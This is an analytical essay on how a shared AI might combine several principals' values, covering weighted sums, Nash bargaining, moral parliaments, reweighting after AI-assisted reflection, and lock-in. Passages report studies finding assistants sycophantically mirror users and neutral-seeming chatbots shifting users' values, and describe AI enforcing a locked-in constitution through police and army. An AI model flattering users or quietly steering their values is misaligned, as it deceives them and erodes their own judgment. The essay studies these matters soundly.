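# Unequal access to AI-assisted reflection and the reweighting of values in a shared AI

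## How are many people's values combined in one AI, and what can be renegotiated?

When several people, companies or governments rely on one artificial intelligence (AI) system, somebody has to settle whose aims it will pursue, and how far. Economists call someone who hands over a task the principal, and whoever acts on the principal's behalf the agent. Problems can arise when the two want different things or know different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies these terms to AI and counts as principals both the people who build or own a system and the people its decisions affect. Here, a principal is any person, group or state whose values a shared AI should serve, and the shared target is the set of aims the principals have agreed on for the AI.

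The principals may later reopen such an agreement. By then, some of them may have used AI to think harder about what they value and changed their minds, while others had no such help. The effect on the shared target depends on how it combines their values.

Rivals have reason to share an AI partly because a race for control is a gamble. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, to control the first artificial general intelligence. Each side has an even chance of winning and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to both. Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only the suffering animals that the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and to keep some of everything. If each side rates that outcome at 60, both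 prefer it to the race. The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of resources is worth less to a side than the last. Someone who valued resources by the square of their quantity would prefer a half chance of everything to a certain half, though Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against sharing a single AI among all humanity, because the system would face the central planner's problem of computing what is best for everyone, and because no developer with a realistic chance of building it has the incentive to do so. These objections count more against one AI for the whole species than against a limited system that a few parties build under contract.

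### The weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the classic recipe in 1955. Suppose that every principal ranks gambles by the average of some numerical score, called utility, and that the AI does the same. Suppose also that whenever all the principals prefer one prospect to another, the AI prefers it as well. Then the AI's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities:

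U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of principal i and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake. Later writers gave correct proofs, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds another.

The theorem does not determine how much weight each person gets. Harsanyi wanted the weights to be equal because he thought a decision-maker who did not know which person he would turn out to be should give each the same probability. Others see reasons for unequal weights. For instance, when an AI must judge what is harmful, its developers might give the most weight to the people directly harmed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions as one justification that these people tend to know more about the harm.

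Developers often combine people's preferences without explicitly choosing weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, they collect comparisons between possible outputs from many paid labellers and train the model on the pooled result. Researchers have shown that pooling comparisons this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each voter's ranking.

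Harsanyi's formula assumes that all principals hold the same beliefs about what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that when beliefs differ, fixed weights fail, and any arrangement that can't be made better for one principal without making it worse for another shifts weight towards the principals whose predictions come true. The formula also assumes that utilities are comparable across people. But utility has no natural unit, so multiplying one person's scores by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying her weight by ten.

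### Bargaining from a fallback

The weighted sum takes no account of what would happen without a deal. Bargaining theory starts there. The disagreement point is what each principal gets if no agreement is reached, and John Nash's solution, in the weighted version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use, selects the option x that maximises

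(U₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (U₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × … × (Uₙ(x) − dₙ)^wₙ

where dᵢ is the utility of the fallback to principal i. Each bracket holds a principal's gain from agreeing, and the weight appears as a power. An option that leaves anyone with no gain scores zero, so the rule steers away from outcomes that ignore somebody entirely. Changing the unit in which one principal measures utility makes no difference to the winner, because it multiplies every option's score by the same factor. Nor does it help a group to split in two, provided the halves divide its weight between them.

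Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a simple example, which they apply to moral theories and which works equally well for two principals, A and B. The first option gives A a utility of 1 and B nothing, the second gives each of them 0.7, and the third gives B 1 and A nothing. The principals may also agree on a lottery between options. With fallbacks of zero and equal weights, both rules choose the middle option. They part company when the weights become lopsided or a fallback improves:

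| Weights of A and B | Fallbacks of A and B | Weighted sum gives A and B | Nash bargaining gives A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.23 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.75 and 0.58 |

In the last row, A gets more only because A has a better alternative to agreement; nobody's wishes or weight have changed. Equal weights therefore do not guarantee equal treatment. Tomasik goes further and argues that any real compromise reflects power, with each side's share roughly matching its chance of winning a fight, even if this seems unfair.

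Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat the unweighted Nash product as one formal ideal for AI that affects many people, with gains measured from a baseline without cooperation. They accept that full bargaining over every decision would take too many resources. One of their shortcuts is to have the parties bargain once over how much each person's welfare should count, then apply the resulting weights when summing welfare in later decisions.

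### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006 for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence (degree of belief) in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

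Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 think that only human welfare matters and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, and want the linguine. Ten care about all animals and accept only the curry, while the last 20 follow a rule against pork and would accept either of the other dishes. Under an ordinary vote, the small blocs could have no influence. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Every vote then changes the odds, so even a large bloc has a reason to bargain with a small one. They expect the curry to win because no delegate strongly objects to it, though they offer this only as a reasonable guess. To avoid occasionally choosing an option with little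 support, they have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then select the option with the most votes.

Much of this changes when the seats stand for people. Kira's credences set the size of each bloc, but a parliament of citizens or states has no such number, so the principals need another rule, such as one seat per person or seats in proportion to power. Within one mind, reflection can directly change the weights: if Kira thinks again and grows surer that clams matter, the delegates who speak for clams gain seats. A citizen who comes to the same conclusion instructs her delegates differently but has the same number of them as before. Somebody else has to decide whether she should have more.

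The lottery trick would also fail with real delegates, who Newberry and Ord concede would see through it, at least over time. They also set aside the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a standard result in voting theory by which most voting systems give voters reasons to misstate their preferences. Imaginary delegates can be assumed to be honest, but real principals may exaggerate, or claim to have reflected when they have not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious fact about what would happen if two moral theories in one person's head failed to agree, but for two governments there usually is one: each builds its own AI, or they race.

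### What a reopening can change

There are good reasons to let principals reopen a shared target. LaCroix argues that nobody can solve alignment once and for all by design, so institutions have to manage it continually and let affected communities contest the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related danger. In their simulations, each person has an assistant that keeps a running record of that person's values and pulls the person back towards it. When the pull is strong and does not adapt, people adjust too slowly to a changing world. The model concerns personal assistants, so it supports only by analogy the worry that a shared AI could lock in a decision that people can no longer undo by revising their values. But negotiating takes effort, which is why Levine and colleagues want stored agreements.

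Renegotiation can change positions, weights or disagreement points. A position is what a principal currently says it wants, written Uᵢ in the formulas. For example, several coastal states might share an AI that manages a cod fishery, and one state with a weight of 0.3 might come to care about the survival of the cod as well as the size of its catch. The AI will behave differently because this state now asks for something else, but the state's weight is still 0.3. If the other states had instead raised its weight to 0.4 and its position had stayed the same, the AI would have pushed harder for that state's catch.

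The distinction holds only if the principals have fixed a common scale. If the converted state reports its concern for cod in numbers ten times as large as its old ones, a weighted sum would treat the new position as a tenfold increase in weight. Principals who use a sum can guard against this by agreeing in advance on a scale, such as 1 for everyone's best outcome and 0 for their worst. A change of units does not affect Nash bargaining, and in the parliament, as Newberry and Ord point out, a view cannot gain influence overall just by declaring more decisions to be very important.

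A party's disagreement point can shift when it revises its values, as well as for unrelated reasons, such as a state acquiring a capable AI of its own. The state that has learned to care about cod now has more to lose if the talks fail and fishing is unrestricted, so it may have to concede more to reach a deal. One principal's change of mind can therefore alter what all the others receive, even if every weight stays fixed.

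### What reflection can change

Reflection means examining one's values in the light of facts, arguments and other people's views, with the possibility of changing them. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how to do this well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes his method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. You start from judgments made while reasonably informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever seems weaker until the principles and judgments agree. The narrow version only makes existing opinions consistent. In the wide version you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields, and you may end up far from where you began. Nobody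 completes the process, because in its pure form it would require considering every relevant argument. How close anyone gets depends on time, information, skill and, increasingly, help from AI, which together make up a principal's reflective resources.

Reflection can have three different results, the first of which is a corrected factual belief. In the fishery example, a state that believed the cod were recovering may learn that they are not and ask for a lower quota, though it still wants the same things as before. Critch and Russell's model uses separate sets of terms for what a principal expects and what it values.

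Or the state may notice and repair an inconsistency, such as demanding quotas by historic catch when that suits it and by population when that does not. Such repairs also matter for the formulas, because a principal who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function to add up. There is usually more than one way to break such a cycle, so the repair involves some choice.

The last possibility is that the state's ultimate values change, and it comes to hold that fish matter for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about how far reflection should license such a change. Some give a person's initial judgments a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows for outright conversion, of the kind a reader of Marx or Nietzsche might undergo. Other principals can check a claim about cod stocks or point out a contradiction, but it is much less clear what they could check when an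 ultimate value changes.

AI-assisted reflection takes resources that principals have in unequal amounts. Early reflectors have already revised their values when a shared AI is reopened for negotiation. Late reflectors have not yet had the means or opportunity to reflect, which is not evidence about whether their values would change if they did. When the two groups renegotiate, they have to consider whether revised values should get extra weight, in addition to replacing the old values, and whether everyone must have had the means to reflect before any weights change.

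## What happens to the shared target when one principal revises its values first?

Suppose two principals, A and B, ask a shared AI to divide a fund of 100 between protecting nature and improving medicine. If nature gets x, medicine gets 100 − x. Both principals care about both causes, but in different proportions. A is about to revise its values, and B has not yet had the chance to reflect.

Principal i ranks the possible splits by

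Uᵢ(x) = aᵢ ln x + (1 − aᵢ) ln(100 − x)

where aᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm, a function that climbs more and more slowly as its input grows. Spending on either cause therefore has diminishing returns, the condition that makes compromise attractive. The number aᵢ is the principal's position. A principal in sole control would spend 100aᵢ on nature, so one with a position of 0.8 wants 80 for nature and 20 for medicine.

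The AI maximises the weighted sum of these utilities. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, collecting the terms gives

U(x) = m ln x + (1 − m) ln(100 − x)

where m = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ is the weighted average of the positions. This has the same form as a single principal's function, so the group behaves like one principal with position m. The slope of U is m/x − (1 − m)/(100 − x). It is positive when x is small and negative when x is large, and it equals zero where m(100 − x) = (1 − m)x, which simplifies to x = 100m. Nature therefore gets 100 times the weighted average of the positions.

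In this example, a principal's weight is its share of the fund, and we get the same result by letting each principal split its share in its own ideal proportions. If A is at 0.8, B is at 0.2 and their weights are equal, A puts 40 of its 50 into nature and B puts in 10 of its 50, so nature receives 50.

### The penalty for honest revision

Now A reflects, perhaps with an AI system that takes it through the evidence on what cheap medicines can do, and its position moves from 0.8 to 0.6. If A reports this, the average falls to 0.4 and nature gets 40. If A keeps quiet, nature still gets 50, which is closer to A's new ideal of 60, so honest reporting leaves A worse off by its own new values.

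This is easy to miss because A may feel better served than before. The gap between A's ideal and the target has shrunk from 30 (80 against 50) to 20 (60 against 40). But if A had said nothing about its revision, the target would have stayed at 50, only 10 from A's new ideal. A's old position, which A now regards as too extreme, helped offset B's influence on the target. Giving it up moves the target 10 units closer to B's ideal of 20, although B has done nothing.

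Reporting a change in its values leaves A worse off only in some cases. If A had moved away from B, to 0.9, nature would have received 55 and A would have gained by reporting the change. A also gains by reporting a very large move towards B, because it then wants nearly the same thing as B. With equal weights, the break-even point is roughly two-thirds of the way from A's old position to B's, which here is about 0.4. Reporting any shorter move towards B leaves A worse off.

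A principal that announces only the revisions that benefit it will therefore disclose revisions that move its values away from the other principal's and conceal most of those that move them closer. If both principals do this, their stated values can move apart while their real values converge.

A could also do better than silence. By claiming a position of 1, it would bring the average to 0.6 and get exactly the 60 it wants. B's best response is to claim 0, which returns the split to 50. The two exaggerations cancel out, as they would have before A reflected, so when both principals misreport freely, A's change of mind doesn't affect the split. A later section discusses voting rules that resist this kind of misreporting.

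Concealment may not help A once B starts to reflect. Suppose A goes on claiming 0.8 and B later moves to 0.5. Nature then gets 65, whereas an honest report would have given it 55. Both are 5 away from A's real ideal of 60, so A has deceived B and gained nothing. If B moves to 0 instead, concealment does help A, because nature gets 40 rather than 30.

### Extra weight for the early reflector

One response is to raise A's weight when A reports its revision. With a weight of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, the average is (2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.2), and nature gets 46.7. That recovers most of what A lost by being honest. A's weight would have to rise to 3/4 to bring nature back to 50.

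Compensation is one reason to do this. Accuracy is another, and it appeals more widely because it does not depend on rewarding anyone. The argument is that A has thought harder than B, so A's present view is some guide to what B will think after reflecting. If the fund has to spend money before then, it should lean towards A to come closer to the split that both will eventually support.

To test this, we need a yardstick. Let it be the split that equal weights would produce once both principals have reflected, and suppose that A stays at 0.6. If B later moves to 0.5, the eventual split is 55. The early split of 46.7 misses it by 8.3, while the 40 that equal weights produced misses it by 15, so raising A's weight has helped. If B moves to 0, the eventual split is 30. Now the early 46.7 is wrong by 16.7 and the early 40 by only 10, so the extra weight has done harm. The table adds two other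 possibilities:

| B's position after reflecting | Eventual split (equal weights) | Error of early split with equal weights (40) | Error of early split with A at 2/3 (46.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 15 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 16.7 |

The accuracy case thus depends on whether late reflectors would move towards early ones, and how far. Let t be the fraction of the distance from B's present position to A's that B will eventually cover. Raising A's weight from 1/2 to v brings the early split closer to the eventual one only if t is greater than v − 1/2. For a weight of 2/3, B has to cover more than a sixth of the distance, ending up above about 0.27, which is not a demanding condition. But if B stays where it is or moves away from A, any extra weight for A makes the early split less accurate.

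Uncertainty about where B will end up doesn't justify raising A's weight either. If B is equally likely to end up at 0.5 or at 0, the average error is 12.5 whether the weights stay equal or A's is raised. On these numbers, the fund should give A more weight only if it thinks B is more likely than not to adopt A's view.

The arguments that persuaded A could also persuade B without bringing the two closer together. Suppose A's move of 0.2 toward medicine came from learning that vaccines save more lives than it had thought. If the same news moved B by the same amount, B would go from 0.2 to 0. The two principals would then agree about vaccines but be as far apart as they were at the start, and B's new position would be the one at which extra weight for A is most harmful.

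### Would late reflectors move towards early ones?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill examine how far reflection leads people to agree. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach the same accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They consider a world with superintelligent advisers, which is far removed from a fund with two causes, and they rely mostly on philosophical argument. Later sections cover the measured effects of today's AI on people's views.

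There is a serious case that AI-assisted reflection would make people's moral views converge. Much moral disagreement may come from disagreement about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes may rest on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call transparent errors, mistakes in reasoning from shared principles that people recognise once someone points them out. AI seems well suited to resolving both kinds of disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect that advanced AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human and let each person explore what they would think after enormous amounts of reflection. Their essay quotes Nick Bostrom, who compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If people disagree because moral reasoning is too hard for human brains, more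 capable minds might settle the disagreement.

In the fund, this would mean that A and B have the same ultimate aims, and that B is at 0.2 only because it underestimates what conservation achieves. Once B has the facts, it joins A at 0.6 and the eventual split is 60. Until then, the most accurate policy would be to give A all the weight. But if A's advantage is a fact that B would accept, A can show B the evidence, and B will change its position without any change to the weights. Extra weight for A is useful only when the money has to be paid out before B can review the evidence.

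Convergence may also depend on the kind of question. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* predicts a lot of agreement on whether it is wrong to enslave people against their will, and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Questions like the second matter less, because individuals can choose different lives for themselves. How much to spend on forests and how much on hospitals falls between the two, because it is partly a matter of taste but A and B have to share one answer.

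Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that advanced AI would very probably give society far more ability to reflect, but they doubt that people would use it in a way that brings their values closer together. Some would reflect only within limits, taking a religion or a commitment to environmentalism as given and asking for advice on how to pursue it. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and can help carry it out, rather than ones who will tell them their values are mistaken. B might likewise ask its AI for the best way to spend money on medicine and never ask whether medicine should get so much.

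Some people would decline to act on what they found through reflection. You might suspect that after endless reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Self-interested people might never have cared what reflection would show. In a newsletter summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that people may avoid reflection that threatens their identity, or may not reflect in time.

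If B behaves in any of these ways, it stays near 0.2, and the table shows that leaning towards A then only adds error. That error is measured against the split after both principals have reflected, which assumes that B would accept the result of reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing, would expect it not to move them, or would see their idealised, reflective self as an alien creature whose advice they did not want. If B would reject its own future conclusions, it has no reason to accept A's revised values as a guide to them.

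Even people who reflect willingly, and without mistakes, may reach different views. If two people start from the same spot and each walks 10 metres in any direction, they will still be close together, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill model each person's views as a point on a plane that wanders at random from a common origin. The expected distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection leaves them twice as far apart. When a reader questioned the choice of two dimensions, Moorhouse agreed that it was arbitrary and said that views would separate faster in more dimensions.

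If B's position in the fund example follows a random walk, it is as likely to go up as down, so the best forecast is B's current position, at least until the walk comes near one end of the scale. The expected value of t is therefore zero. B may change its mind a great deal, but A's view doesn't help predict the direction, so equal weights remain the best guess. Reweighting would require a pull toward A's position, which a random walk lacks. Whether real reflection has such a pull is the central question, and the model assumes an answer to it.

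Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, good reasoning may draw people's beliefs towards the same truths. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people might find the truth strange and be unwilling to act on it, or even to learn it. B might come to believe that nature deserves 60 and still ask for 20, and the fund would not change because it responds to what principals ask for.

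If moral realism is false, there may be nothing for views to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ethics as having many "free parameters". Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They might also differ in how they reflect, such as how much they trust their first intuitions or how far they are willing to move from their starting point. Resolving contradictions and correcting factual errors would not settle these choices.

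Present-day agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after reflection. People with very different outlooks value health and wealth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end when people have enough of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. People also conform under pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after the US federal government had pressed the church to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Someone who saw only the change in belief might attribute it to reflection.

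The survey evidence is mixed. According to the World Values Survey, which the essay cites, societies tend to move from traditional towards secular values as they grow richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which they say they have not vetted. It found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Neither result isolates the effect of reflection, since incomes, laws and religions were also changing.

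A reader offered a more hopeful mechanism in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). Most people never look for moral truth, the reader suggested, but some do, and their slow, steady influence on the others could add up to a large change over generations. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive on average, and that worse views may spread more easily. The reader conceded the point but doubted that truer views would tend to be less persuasive.

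This exchange matters for the fund because persuasion and reflection are hard to tell apart from the outside. If A receives extra weight, and with it more influence over the information B sees, B's values may well move towards A's. The extra weight would then have helped make the forecast that justified it come true.

I think these arguments work better against a strong claim than against the modest one that reweighting needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that nearly everyone will converge on nearly the same correct view, which they think a near-best future would require without bargaining. The fund only needs B to cover a sixth of the distance to A. Two principals could correct some factual errors, drop a few inconsistencies and meet that condition while still disagreeing forever about ultimate values. The parallel shift towards medicine and the undirected walk are stronger objections to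 the accuracy case, because they show that B can learn a great deal without moving any closer to A.

Reflection might change how a principal values additional resources, as well as its position. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that reflection with superintelligent help would make people more likely to value resources linearly, so that the thousandth unit counts for as much as the first. If A and B both came to value the two causes this way, the group's utility would be mx + (1 − m)(100 − x). The AI would then give everything to medicine whenever m is below 1/2, and everything to nature whenever it is above. With A at 0.6 and B at 0.2, m passes 1/2 when A's weight passes 3/4, so a change in weights that shifts the compromise by only a few units today could later move the entire fund.

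### Deciding before the others have reflected

So far, a mistake about B has cost only one round of spending. If A and B can reopen the agreement after B has reflected, the next split will follow from their new positions, whether that is 55, 30 or another figure. The mistake is more dangerous when it affects a decision they cannot reopen.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change.

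The effect of B's later reflection on the fund depends heavily on what A and B lock in. If they fix the amount, so that nature gets 46.7 every year, B's reflection will change nothing. If they fix a rule, such as equal weights applied to the principals' current positions, the split will change as their positions do. If they fix A's weight at 2/3, the split will still respond to B, but less than it would under equal weights. If B moves to 0.5, nature then gets 56.7 rather than the 55 it would get under equal weights, a small error. If B moves to 0, nature gets 40 rather than 30. On the accuracy argument, A's extra weight stood in for reflection that B had not yet done, so it has no purpose once B has done it.

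People have always tried to make their decisions permanent, and they have mostly failed because they die and their successors want other things. MacAskill argues that AI could remove this limit. A dominant power could train a highly capable AI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, give the AI control of the police and the army, and store copies of the original in several places. The power could periodically load an original copy to check that the AI's successors had not drifted from their goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, though each would need to verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. All this assumes AI far more capable than a system that allocates a budget,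 and he presents it as reasonably likely, not certain.

A should lock in a split early only if it expects a later one to be further from its ideal of 60 than the 46.7 it can get now. If it expects B to move to 0, it should lock in now, because waiting will bring the split down to 30. If it expects B to move to 0.5, it should wait, because the later split will be 55. An early reflector that believes others will come round to its view therefore has little reason to make the present bargain permanent. If it asks for extra weight because B will eventually agree, and also asks that nobody reopen the deal, B has good reason to be suspicious.

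Better AI may help a principal both reflect sooner and gain power faster. MacAskill argues that when AI is rapidly improving AI, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes one way this could happen, in which a country or company uses a temporary technological lead to seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and then outgrows its rivals without fighting them. A principal in that position would not need the others to grant it more weight, since it could do without the agreement.

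Lock-in can also build gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who can be fairly sure of holding power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A could do something similar with a temporary weight of 2/3 if the weights also governed votes on procedure. It might first use its majority to lengthen the interval between reopenings, so B would reach each negotiation later and with less left to decide.

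The date of a bargain can change its result even when nobody is scheming. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Nash bargaining held now could satisfy many people with few resources, because most of what they want is a modest amount of ordinary goods. Once the same people are very rich, their desire for additional resources will be much harder to satisfy, and the same procedure will give a different result.

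One advantage of bargaining early is that ignorance can make agreement easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people may be more willing to accept a widely endorsed process of reflection now, while nobody knows their reflective preferences, than after they have reflected. Before A changed its mind, neither principal knew who would move or in which direction, so both might have accepted a rule that compensated honest revisions. Afterwards, both know that A would receive the compensation and B would provide it. This is a reason to settle the rules for revision early and leave the split itself open.

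In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill proposes a way to avoid lock-in using the same snowball effect that makes it dangerous. By "viatopia" he means a society on track to reach a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. The leading country might pause AI development for a month and then decide whether it needs another, rather than ask for decades of reflection at once. A constitutional convention might adopt a constitution that lasts only a year, then renegotiate it with a better understanding of what is at stake. He hopes that people who reflect a little will see that they should reflect more.

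A commenter, Jacob Watts, raised two objections. Entrenched leaders keep wanting power, which explains why their terms get longer, but the people at a convention may stop wanting to deliberate at all. And a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, could itself lead gradually to lock-in. Both objections apply to the fund. A and B could agree on each split for only one year, or hold part of the money in reserve, which a later section examines. But if B has no more time, information or AI help at the end of the year than it had at the beginning, it will return to the negotiation at 0.2, and the renewal will repeat the original decision.

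## Does AI help people reflect, and how far does it move their views?

Giving extra weight to a principal that reflects early makes sense only if the other principals, with the same help, would move towards its view. Experiments on AI help can test parts of that forecast. They show how a conversation with an AI system affects people's opinions, but most last only minutes and ask about policies or everyday dilemmas, while the forecast is about states rethinking their ultimate values.

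### Four kinds of help

Some tools present the other side's arguments. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a chatbot for issues such as abortion, immigration and war. The user picks an issue and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone with opposing values, and a third argues from that profile. Writing the profile first should stop the third agent from drifting towards the user's framing of the issue. Afterwards, other models pick out points of agreement, moral themes and signs of humility in the conversation.

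Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' prototype chatbot is meant to help users understand their own commitments better, whether or not they change them. They have not yet run a trial to test whether it does. Sixteen experts who tried the prototype in February 2026 warned that users might treat the exchange as a contest to win, or hold more firmly to beliefs tied to their identity when the chatbot challenged them.

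A Socratic questioner takes no side and asks users to examine their reasons. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain the appeal with a story about two friends, Sonja and Rahij, who are planning a walk when Rahij notices that it is raining. He can tell Sonja, in which case her belief depends on his reliability, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. Landes and colleagues want moral AI to do the equivalent of pointing. People who only follow advice go back to their old habits when the adviser is gone, and with less practice they may become worse at moral reasoning.

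Other systems mediate between members of a group. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible statements of common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts, a step that *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls a simulated election. Members then vote and write critiques, which the machine uses to produce a second round of drafts.

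Some proposals are for an adviser that checks a person's choices against their declared principles. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu called theirs an artificial moral advisor. It would have no emotions or lapses of attention, and would respect a few limits set by experts, such as never recommending theft. If you told it you wanted to be more altruistic, it might advise you to give away most of your spare income, and you might then reconsider your spending or your principle.

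### Do moral advisers assume fixed values?

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that people have no stable set of principles to declare. They cite psychological research suggesting that people construct their moral values as needed, in response to the situation and the available options. If so, a user could never give an adviser her "true" values, free of bias. Her values may also change, slowly over years or suddenly after an event such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. The adviser would keep applying the old ones until she noticed the change and updated it.

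Liu and colleagues also question whether an adviser should remove every inconsistency. When people assign blame, they consider intention, control and the size of the harm, but when they give praise, they mostly consider the motive. Liu and colleagues think the two practices serve different purposes, since blame punishes and praise builds relationships. An adviser that enforced one standard for both would remove a useful difference.

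For a shared AI, the worry is that a principal with such an adviser would come to a reopening with its existing opinions made more consistent but otherwise unchanged, which is reflection only in a narrow sense.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, accepts that people's values change and asks which version of the user an adviser should serve. The adviser could "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she currently wants, including her temporary lapses. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem. He proposes an adviser that keeps two revisable models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she hopes to become, and reasons with her about the gap between them, which he calls co-reasoning. For example, if a guest who had hoped to give up meat is deciding whether to eat a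 meat dish that a generous host has cooked, the adviser would ask whether she has changed her mind or is merely giving in. Lang expects that users who keep deliberating and deciding for themselves will be harder to steer towards values that are not their own.

Co-reasoning answers the objection that advisers must treat values as fixed, but Lang says the adviser would have to be a competent partner in every area of philosophy. It would also have to be willing to disagree. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that current training, which rewards responses people like, teaches assistants to mirror the user's views. Two people on opposite sides of a question can then both feel confirmed by the same system. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, tended to follow the user on contested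 questions and did poorly at changing position only for good reasons.

### When do views change?

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes close to testing whether an AI that leaves decisions to users also leaves their values unchanged. The researchers asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. Before writing about the second dilemma, most participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to act as a thinking partner without recommending an action or promoting any value. A control group instead read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. After each dilemma, everyone completed a standard questionnaire about how much they prioritised different values.

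People who had talked to an AI prioritized personal concerns over social ones more than the control group did, especially self-enhancement values such as achievement and power. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. All three systems moved people in similar directions. Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict who had shifted, so they would be a poor guide to how much the conversation had influenced someone. These results weaken Lang's safeguard, because an AI that never recommends anything still chooses which considerations to raise and how long to spend on them.

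People's positions on particular issues seem harder to move. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Participants' own positions did not shift meaningfully, but talking to an apparent opponent who agreed with them reduced the gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 11%, compared with talking to an agreeable supporter of their own party. Conversations that defied expectations also scored as well as or better than the others on measures of deliberation, although people found them less satisfying.

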